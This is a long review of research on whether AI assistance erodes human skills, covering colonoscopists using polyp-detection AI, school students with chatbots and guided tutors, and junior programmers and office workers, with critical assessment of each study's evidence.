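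There is even less evidence from other specialties. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence about doctors' skills after exposure to AI, the Polish one. The mammography experiment tested what doctors do when they expect help, not how well they read scans after months of having it.

### What the AI adds while it is running

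Losing unassisted skill may be worth it if AI finds enough polyps that doctors would have missed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, but they suspect this figure is too high. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, the unassisted procedures in those trials were worse than normal, which made AI look better by comparison. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, nearly three points higher than without it in the same period but three points lower than before AI was introduced. After adjustment, the difference from the rate before AI could be due to chance.

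Trials in ordinary practice have also been less encouraging. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, studied Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit, where doctors used AI in 97% of eligible colonoscopies for three months. The doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of screening and surveillance patients, compared with 41.8% in an equal number of earlier procedures. A comparison with five other units that did not use AI also showed no significant benefit. The study was not randomised, although Margondai and colleagues call it a randomised trial. Ladabaum and colleagues thought that some doctors might have exposed the bowel wall less carefully because they trusted the AI to catch what they missed. A randomised trial of 497 patients by Maas, Rath and colleagues, *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday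 setting* (2024), also found almost no difference, with rates of 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without it.

Those studies were too small to rule out a modest gain, and a far larger study has since found one. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where 42 facilities received AI and 97 did not. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of about five percentage points. Because whole facilities went without the AI, their doctors could not have become dependent on it, so the study largely avoids the problem that Budzyń and colleagues raised about earlier trials.

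Whether patients benefit overall depends on how often doctors work without the AI. Suppose the doctors at a clinic initially find adenomas in 284 of every 1,000 patients, as the Polish doctors did. After they get used to AI, they find them in only 224 of every 1,000 patients they examine without it. The table shows how many patients per 1,000 they would find adenomas in, using three different detection rates with AI.

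| With AI, doctors do | AI always on | AI off for 1 patient in 10 | AI off for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points better than before (veterans' hospitals) | 334 | 323 | 279 |
| no better than before (Stanford) | 284 | 278 | 254 |
| 3 points worse than before (Poland) | 253 | 250 | 239 |

In the first row, the clinic finds more than it used to as long as the AI is on for at least 55% of patients. A rare breakdown would hardly matter, much as airliners became safer even though pilots got less practice. In the second row, the equipment the clinic bought can only make its results worse. The first row is the most likely of the three because the veterans' hospitals provide by far the best evidence. But adding five points to a Polish clinic's rate is crude, since American veterans are mostly men and have more adenomas.

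Finding more adenomas doesn't necessarily reduce cancer. Most of the extra ones may be small and would never have become dangerous, and the veterans' study found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI can also lead doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. The veterans' hospitals had no comparable increase in unnecessary removals.

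### Trainees

Doctors who train with AI from the first day may never learn to search for polyps as experienced doctors have. Jason Dominitz, who led the veterans' study, wonders whether AI will teach trainees "to look for green boxes rather than to look for polyps". In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov made a similar point and added that current AI doesn't warn doctors when they have left part of the bowel wall unseen or withdrawn the camera too quickly. A trainee who relied on the boxes could therefore miss polyps that never came into view.

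None of the studies of unassisted performance tests this. The Polish doctors were veterans, and the Japanese study left out procedures by novices. Pedersen's less experienced group comes closest, but everyone in it had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and some had done several hundred. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection improved after about 140 supervised colonoscopies, and other research in which it stayed level after the first 300. These doctors may therefore have done much of their learning before they used the AI.

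A proper test would randomly assign new trainees to learn with or without AI, then compare how well both groups do without it after several hundred procedures. Training without AI could harm some patients. If AI raises the detection rate by five percentage points, a trainee who does 300 colonoscopies without it will miss adenomas in about 15 patients whose adenomas would have been found with it. A supervisor could prevent most of these misses by watching a second screen where the AI draws boxes around suspected polyps, and speaking up only when the trainee has gone past one.

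### Practising without AI

Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have regular sessions with the AI switched off, formal tests of competence, and special teaching about flat polyps that are hard to see. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar sessions for qualified doctors, with patients or in simulation, much as American regulators encourage airlines to let pilots fly by hand. Neither letter cites a trial showing that such sessions work.

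The Polish study accidentally tested part of the idea, with discouraging results. Its doctors worked without the AI in nearly half their colonoscopies, more than any hospital is likely to schedule for practice, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the fall, days without it are not enough to prevent one. Deliberate practice might work better, because someone could tell the doctors afterwards what they had missed. If the AI did not cause the fall, practice sessions may be unnecessary for experienced doctors, and some patients would lose the benefit of the AI during them.

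Budzyń and colleagues suggest AI that explains its markings, and "cognitive forcing", which makes people reach their own judgement before they accept the machine's. In their reply to the letters, they say behavioural research offers some support for such techniques, but warn that few studies have checked these effects against outcomes that matter to patients.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to record detection rates with and without AI separately. This would cost little, but it would be slow to reveal a problem. By a standard calculation, a clinic would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies before introducing the AI and another 820 afterwards to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The average doctor in the Polish study did about 34 in the period after the AI was introduced. Hospitals could learn about individual doctors sooner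 by showing them all the same recorded colonoscopies, with the AI off, and counting the polyps they noticed. This would remove the effect of differences between patients, but a doctor who did well on the recordings could still draw the camera back too fast to see behind the folds of a real bowel.

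## School students with chatbots and AI tutors

Researchers have run the kind of trial that is missing for trainee doctors on teenagers learning mathematics. One experiment also compared two versions of the same AI, which helps to show whether the harm comes from using AI at all or from its design.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied. The students practised on a set of problems, then took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

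Only the practice period differed between classes. Some students had just their textbook and notes. Others also had a laptop with either an open chatbot, which worked much like ChatGPT, or a guided tutor. Both programs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The table gives average scores out of 100, calculated from the estimated effects.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
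| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with students who had only books, the chatbot group scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam. The tutor group scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The chatbot group's estimated exam loss is 5.4 points, but the data fit any loss from about 1 to 10 points. For the tutor group, the data fit anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2.

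Students with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. The exam came at the end of the same session, so the experiment can't show how much either group remembered a month later.

### How the tutor differed

The two programs looked identical on the screen but differed in instructions that students couldn't see. In the chatbot, GPT-4 was given the problem and told to act as a tutor and to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer usually got one.

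The tutor's instructions were much longer. GPT-4 had to ask what the student had done so far and where they were stuck, and give no help until the student replied. It then had to reveal as little as possible, adding more only if the student still struggled. A hint could include the next step but never the whole solution. The tutor could tell students whether an answer was right, and it asked those who answered correctly without help to explain their answer.

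Teachers also supplied the solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and suggested asking a student who hadn't started what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student said the slope was 2, the tutor had to point out that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope, which is 2/3.

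The tutor withheld answers, but it also had the correct ones. When Bastani and colleagues asked the chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. They then checked whether its mistakes had misled students. If so, the chatbot group should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot got wrong. Errors in reasoning had no clear effect on these results, but the estimate is so imprecise that such errors could still account for much of the group's loss on the exam.

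High-school students could easily have caught the chatbot's arithmetic errors, but these lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. This suggests that many students copied the answers without reading them, and their most common message was "What is the answer?" If copying caused the harm, a more accurate chatbot would not prevent it. Today's models would solve nearly all these problems, so students would get better practice marks for even less work.

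The experiment tested the tutor's features together, so it can't show whether withholding the answer would have been enough without the teachers' notes. Students' very high practice scores with the tutor are also a poor guide to how much they learned, because they could keep trying until the program confirmed that they were right.

### Homework in a Chinese county

Students can do their homework with any AI they like, including tools not designed to protect their learning. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of school records, up to June 2025, for 26,811 secondary-school students in one county in central China. Over this period, the share of students using AI rose from almost zero to about 80%. The most popular tools included the general-purpose chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek.

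The study compares the change in students' scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among similar students who never used it. For example, if a student's average falls from 100 to 81 while similar non-users go from 100 to 101, the estimated effect is a loss of 20. This method removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but it assumes their scores would have moved in parallel if neither had used AI.

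Within about six months of starting to use AI, students' homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and the time they spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to around 45. But their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. The damage took longer to appear in entrance exams, which cover several years of work. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam.

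The students who lost most seem to have been those who let AI do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users finished their assignments faster than the quickest students without AI. The AI users who still took as long as non-users did about as well as them in exams. Students who reported using AI for an hour a week or less lost about 5%, while those who used it for at least five hours lost about 30%.

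Shorter homework alone doesn't fully explain losses this large. A 20% fall equalled 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put a previously average student below roughly nine in ten students who didn't use AI. Yet the shorter homework cut total study time, including lessons, by only 5 or 6%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that solving problems teaches more than other kinds of study, and that these students probably also used AI for smaller tasks and then found lessons harder to follow.

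Something else that changed when students started using AI may have caused their scores to fall. For example, a teenager who gets a smartphone may install a chatbot and several games in the same week. Strömberg and colleagues reply that hardly any non-users saw their exam scores fall so much, even in 2022 and 2023, when most students were still not using AI. This is a fairly good reply, but it doesn't rule out a cause that tends to arrive with the chatbot.

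The starting dates are a bigger problem. Students reported them from memory in June 2025, although teachers had asked them to check their registration dates. Some said they had started in September or October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the study finds that they were losing about 25% by early 2023. It is hard to see which tool could have done their homework so well. The entrance-exam figures depend on students who said they had started by June 2023, but Doubao did not exist until that August. China had also banned ChatGPT, though some students got around the ban. The estimates for students who started in 2024 and 2025 are therefore more believable than the long-run estimates.

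Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, also conclude that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on maths problems and how much they learn from them. The Chinese study's main finding was that homework marks and exam marks moved in opposite directions, which matches the Turkish experiment. The size of the loss is much less certain. By June 2025, the estimated loss after five months of use had shrunk to 16%, perhaps because students or teachers had begun to adapt.

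### Asking for help and giving up

Students who copy an answer skip the work they learn from. Having help available might also make people less willing to work when it is gone, much as the Polish doctors may not have looked as hard on days without AI.

Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of AI help in randomised experiments on mathematics and reading. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports that after brief AI help, people persisted less and did worse on their own. Trattner cautions that this doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. Someone who gives up early once may still know how to solve the problem.

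It may also matter when people ask for help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 American adults puzzles that required putting six objects in order by following five rules. Everyone worked alone at first. For the next 20 minutes, some could press a button to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the position of one object for a small deduction in points. Everyone then worked alone again.

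Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time on a puzzle before first asking for help improved more. How often people asked did not predict improvement, after controlling for their initial ability and the time they spent thinking on their own. One extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. So someone who thinks for two minutes and then asks for three hints may learn more than someone who immediately asks for one.

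This is only a correlation, and a fairly weak one. People chose when to ask for help, and those who waited may have been more interested in the puzzles. People who never asked also counted as working independently the whole time, so the measure partly compares users with non-users.

Wu and colleagues randomly varied the price of help, which gives better evidence about cause and effect. In the last phase, people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those offered none, but they were just as accurate. People who had paid more for help took only 87 seconds. Overall, the group with cheap help improved less than the group without any, but the difference could well be due to chance.

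The most famous study of AI and effort is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT released in 2025. They recorded electrical activity in people's brains while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions and had more trouble recalling what they had written. But the study had only 54 participants, and only 18 returned for a final session in which they switched between ChatGPT and no tool. One would also expect weaker brain activity when a program does most of the task, so the result isn't evidence of lasting harm. Exam scores are a far better measure of what students have learned.

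### Did any tutor do better than ordinary teaching?

The guided tutor in Turkey prevented a loss but produced no gain over a textbook. Some other tutors have done better. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a Harvard trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which physics students took one lesson in a well-run class with plenty of discussion and another with an AI tutor made for the course. The lesson each student took with the tutor was chosen at random. Students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor as in class and, according to Strömberg and colleagues, in less time.

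This trial is the clearest case of an AI tutor beating good teaching, but it covered only two lessons and tested students immediately afterwards. Harvard undergraduates are also unusually good at studying. The trial can't show whether a 13-year-old who dislikes mathematics would benefit from a year with such a tutor.

Oreopoulos and Low also describe encouraging results from schools. In Ghana, a WhatsApp maths tutor that students used in two school sessions a week raised their progress by about 0.36 standard deviations. In five British schools, AI wrote messages to students who had misunderstood something, and an expert tutor checked each message before sending it. Those students did at least as well as students with a human tutor alone. In both trials, the school or the software started the conversation, so students didn't have to decide to ask for help.

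Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer experiment of their own in 18 middle schools in Tennessee during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Students who were behind in mathematics had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen year groups, these students spent the session practising on Khan Academy, an educational website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, available in a chat window. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and doesn't supply answers. Other year groups continued with their usual sessions, which mixed teaching with practice software that had no AI tutor.

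The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. A student who took part throughout the second year gained an estimated 0.14. Sal Khan, the website's founder, says in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the 0.14 figure is the one to focus on. Human tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.3 on average, but intensive ones often cost several thousand dollars a year for each student, compared with about $15 for the Tennessee programme.

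Khanmigo may have had little to do with these gains. They were about as large as other research would predict for the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos and Low didn't randomly assign some students to use the website without Khanmigo, so they can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises. But the median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised.

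### A tutor that students ignore

Nearly every student in Tennessee tried Khanmigo, and it was always one click away. But the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested questions, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reports that many students sent off-topic messages or tried to persuade Khanmigo to give them the answer.

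LA School Report described another programme in which students were supposed to use an AI tutor for an hour a week, but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another. If the full hour would have raised their scores by 0.3 standard deviations over a year, as a human tutor might, and the benefit is proportional to the time spent, five minutes a week would raise them by only 0.025, which even a large trial could easily miss.

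None of these studies let students choose between an open chatbot and a guided tutor. In Turkey, researchers assigned each class a program, and staff made sure that students opened nothing else. Students with the tutor used it more seriously over the four sessions, asking for help and offering their own answers, but they had little alternative because the tutor usually would not give them the solution.

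The indirect evidence suggests that most students wouldn't choose a tutor that gives hints over one that gives answers. Chinese students could have asked their chatbots for hints, but most apparently asked for answers. Tennessee students had a tutor that gave only hints, and they mostly didn't use it. *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, a World Bank article, raises the concern that losses from unrestricted use could be larger than the gains from carefully run programmes. A school can provide a guided tutor at little cost, but a student with a phone can photograph the same problem and get the full solution in seconds.

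Designers have tried to make the guided version harder to ignore. Since January 2026, Khanmigo has opened automatically when a student starts an exercise, and Khan Academy has since redesigned it to join in during practice. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested AI help together with a system that aims for students to get three correct answers in a row (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026). The system alone did not improve results on a later test. Adding AI produced the most encouraging results, but the gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material students had already practised.

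Grading can also encourage students to copy. In the Turkish experiment, practice scores counted towards students' grades, so copying an answer could earn a better mark. A teacher could remove this incentive by grading only work done without AI, although some students would then skip the homework.

Scheduling practice during the school day may be more effective. The Tennessee schools did this, and their students practised on Khan Academy for about 30 more minutes a week as a result. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a larger change in India, where schools set aside time for Khan Academy and staff supervised its use. Weekly practice rose from about 7 minutes to 47, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks. The researchers attribute this gain to the organisation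 and supervision, since students already had access to the website and its exercises.

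## Programmers and other beginners in office work

Unlike a student who copies homework from a chatbot, a programmer who copies code from one may have done the useful work her employer pays her for, as long as somebody can tell whether the code works. Beginners used to write much of the simple code and learned the trade that way. If AI writes that code, they could lose both the work and the practice.

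### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and six months later he put the share at well over 30%. Coding tools have improved a lot since then. Anthropic claimed in its essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026. These are the companies' own figures, and both sell AI that writes code.

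An outside estimate is lower than Anthropic's. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions (small units of a program) from the United States, and that this had raised output by only 3.6%. Their data are older than Anthropic's, so both figures could be right.

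The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much human work it has replaced. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, and an AI adds 400 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written. The AI's share is 80%, but she still writes as much as before.

### More code than software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. The average active developer submitted about 21 a month before the order and 44 a month by April 2026.

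Part of that rise might have happened without AI. The researchers compared developers who took up AI with colleagues in the same months whose use had not changed, and estimated a gain of about 46%. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest came as they used it more. The researchers found little sign of a gain in the company's older code. The company placed no limit on spending on AI tools and had plenty of new code to write, so most firms would probably gain less.

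The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so the company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they can undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, which can take years.

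Much of the extra code also never becomes a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Those who adopted the full range of AI tools, including agents that work unattended, recorded 180% more sets of changes. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, or versions ready for people to use. More new apps also appeared on four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

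Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that AI's code and human effort are strong complements. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that more of one can't make up for a lack of the other at all. If code and human effort count equally, an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple, this gives

output = (½C^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H is the human effort that goes into checking and finishing it. Both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26% if people do no more checking than before.

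By this estimate, AI should make people who can judge code more valuable. Beginners usually can't do that yet, so they may have to compete with AI while their senior colleagues benefit from it.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this difference in the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. They divided them into fifths and counted workers of each age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

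Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110. The study's headline figure is that 19% gap. About half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young programmers and clerks lost their work. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

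Experienced workers in the exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%. Employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in them did not leave or lose their jobs more often than other young workers. Suppose a company has 40 programmers aged 22 to 25, and ten of them turn 26 each year. If it hires only eight replacements, the group shrinks by two a year even though nobody has lost a job. This is still displacement if AI caused it, but the people displaced are those the company would otherwise have hired, and they may never find out.

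The best evidence that AI contributed to the decline comes from how people use Claude in different occupations. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly asked Claude to do tasks for them, but not in the same way where they mostly used it to help them work. In the terms used earlier, AI looks like a substitute for young workers in some occupations and a complement in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not proof of cause. Some of the differences between exposed and unexposed occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

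### Is remote work to blame?

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, proposed remote work as another explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The jobs that AI can help with are mostly jobs people can do at home, and many employers switched to remote work shortly before AI arrived. Beginners need supervision and learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so remote work makes them harder to train. Using records of 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries, they argued that it was premature to blame AI for the fall.

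Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused the early part of the decline. But remote work doesn't easily explain why the gap in the payroll data was still widening in mid-2026, years after offices had reopened.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Before adjustment, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduced the difference to 15 points. Adjusting instead for the share of workers with degrees reduced it to 9. With both adjustments and another for sensitivity to interest rates, the difference was 8 points, and the data were consistent with anything from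 19 points less growth to 3 points more.

In these data, remote work by itself explains little of the gap, but education might explain a lot of it. Adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect, though, because AI is good at what people learn from textbooks. The researchers found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that education is not the whole explanation.

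A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain. But the economist Joshua Mask found no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI, though those in jobs suited to remote work earned less than others, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

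Unemployment among graduates can rise only slightly even when many of them can't start the careers they would once have had. The lack of a sudden jump, which is another reason some economists doubt the AI explanation, is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that 20 of every 100 computer-science graduates who would once have become programmers can't find such a job. If 14 of them take other work, four return to university and two keep looking, unemployment rises by only about two percentage points, because the other 18 aren't counted as unemployed.

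Each kind of data therefore misses something different:

| Data | What they can show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Monthly employment by age and occupation | New firms, part-time workers, and what happens to people nobody hires |
| Hiring records and job advertisements | Whom employers take on or look for, in several countries | Whether employers mean to fill the jobs they advertise |
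| National surveys | How many people in the whole country want work and have none | Changes in small groups, such as 23-year-old programmers |
| Exposure scores | Which occupations AI could affect | Whether a particular employer uses AI |

Comparing similar firms that did and did not adopt AI would give better evidence about the cause. But firms that are growing or short of money may be more likely to adopt AI, so even this comparison could mislead.

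### Learning a new tool with AI

Young people who do get hired may learn less on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could supply a complete solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

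The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. A likely reason is that the AI users had met fewer errors themselves. The typical programmer without AI ran into three during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical AI user ran into one.

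This is a small case of never-skilling, but it is weaker evidence about beginners than it appears. The participants already knew how to program and were new only to Trio. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, described them as mostly junior in its account of the study, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They also took the quiz straight after the tasks, and none of them needed Trio for their job.

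Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted most of them into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
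| Started by asking questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check or repair their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did nearly as well as those without AI and took no longer than the average AI user. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, so the effort that helped seems to have been thinking about the code.

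The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, so an employer can't assume that telling a beginner to ask for explanations will raise her score to 65% or more. To find out, researchers would have to assign programmers at random to different ways of using AI and make sure they complied. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

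### Why customer-support workers kept some of their gains

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), an earlier study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, had a more encouraging result. It covered more than 5,000 people who answered technical questions by text chat for a software company. An AI suggested replies, which the workers could send, change or ignore. With the AI, they solved about 15% more problems an hour. New and less skilled workers gained most, and after two months with AI they did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no AI.

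The AI sometimes broke down without warning. During these outages, workers who had used it still finished their chats faster than they had before they got it, and those who had followed its suggestions closely improved more. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, by contrast, those who let the AI write everything were among the worst on the quiz.

The difference probably comes largely from what people see when the AI helps. A support worker reads a good reply, sends it, and finds out within a minute whether it solved the customer's problem. When another customer asks the same question a month later, she can reuse the reply from memory. The suggestion is an example of what she needs to learn. A programmer who pastes in working code sees the answer but not the mistakes and repairs that usually lead to it, and the quiz tested finding mistakes most severely. The support workers also had months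 of practice, while the programmers had barely half an hour.

The studies also measured different things. Trattner distinguishes between how much worse a person performs when a tool disappears and how using the tool has changed what the person can do. Suppose a support worker solves 100 problems a week before she gets AI, 115 with it, and 106 during an outage. The drop from 115 to 106 makes her look dependent on the AI, though she solves more problems without it than she did at the start. But if ordinary practice would have brought her to 110 by then, she has learned less than she would have without AI. Shen and Tamkin compare AI users with people who practised without AI to detect this kind of loss.

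Not all office work is like customer support. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did data analysis with AI's help, but did it less well without that help. They compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Nobody knows which result is more typical of office work. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that AI companies' usage records show what people do with AI but not what they can do alone. She proposes linking those records, with users' consent, to tests they take without AI.

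### Who pays to train a beginner?

Today's reviewers learned to judge code by writing it, often badly, while someone more experienced corrected them. If firms stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run out of people with this experience. But each firm has a good reason to let other firms do the training.

The following figures are invented. A company pays a beginner $70,000 a year, and a senior colleague spends time worth $20,000 a year supervising her. She produces simple code worth $75,000 a year, so the company loses $15,000 a year. After two years she is fully trained, and her work is then worth $10,000 a year more than her salary. The company recovers its $30,000 loss in three more years if she stays.

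Now suppose an AI can produce the same simple code for $5,000. The company would lose $85,000 a year by employing her, or $170,000 over the two years, and would need 17 years to recover that money. Few programmers stay at one company that long, and a rival that has spent nothing on training can offer her a higher salary.

Economists usually expect people to pay for training in skills that are useful to many employers by accepting a lower wage. But her code is worth $5,000 a year and her supervision costs $20,000, so even if she worked for nothing, she would have to pay the company $15,000 a year. English families once paid craftsmen to take their children as apprentices, but many graduates today could not afford two years without a salary.

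By this calculation, AI and remote work can both be part of the explanation, because remote work makes supervision more expensive and AI lowers the value of what a beginner produces. Lambert and Schindler, quoted in Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI*, warn that the difficulty of training people remotely can "erode the value proposition" of investing in them. A firm that could barely justify hiring beginners in 2019 might have stopped after either change, and would be even more likely to stop after both.

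Beginners who are hired may also get less teaching. Programmers learn from colleagues' comments on their code, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on a much smaller share of it than before. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports something similar in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. Most pull requests made with AI closed without any explicit review, and those from contributors with little stake in the project passed with less scrutiny than those from core members. One remedy is to have people work in the same office. At a large American firm, feedback on code rose by 18.3% when software engineers did so, and younger ones benefited most, according to Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be to Blame for Gen Z's Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026). However, the senior engineers who give the feedback have less time for their own work.

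AI could reduce that cost if it taught as well as it coded. The support workers learned in two months what had taken others more than six, and some coding assistants now have a mode that explains what they are doing. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) doubt that AI companies have any economic reason to protect their users' skills. That is a little too strong, since an employer might pay more for an assistant that trained its staff. But the employer would still face the problem that trained staff can leave.

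Governments can make all employers share the cost of training. Since 2017, large British employers have paid an apprenticeship levy of 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million, and can claim money back for training, so a firm that trains nobody still bears part of the cost. But the number of new apprentices in England fell sharply in the levy's first year, and many employers spent the money on courses for existing staff. A levy meant to help beginners would have to pay only for people in their first job.

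Firms may instead be betting that AI will soon be as good at reviewing code as it is at writing it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI already reviewed 84% of pull requests, though nobody has shown that it catches what an experienced person would. Software companies won't need the beginners they didn't hire if the bet succeeds, but if it fails, they may not find out until their senior programmers start to retire. If training takes eight years, replacements wouldn't be ready in time.

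## Go and chess players after the machines won

Chess and Go programs have been stronger than any person for years, yet children still spend thousands of hours learning both games. Tournament rules forbid help from a machine, so every honest result also measures how well people play unaided. A software company, by contrast, may stop training beginners once AI can do their work.

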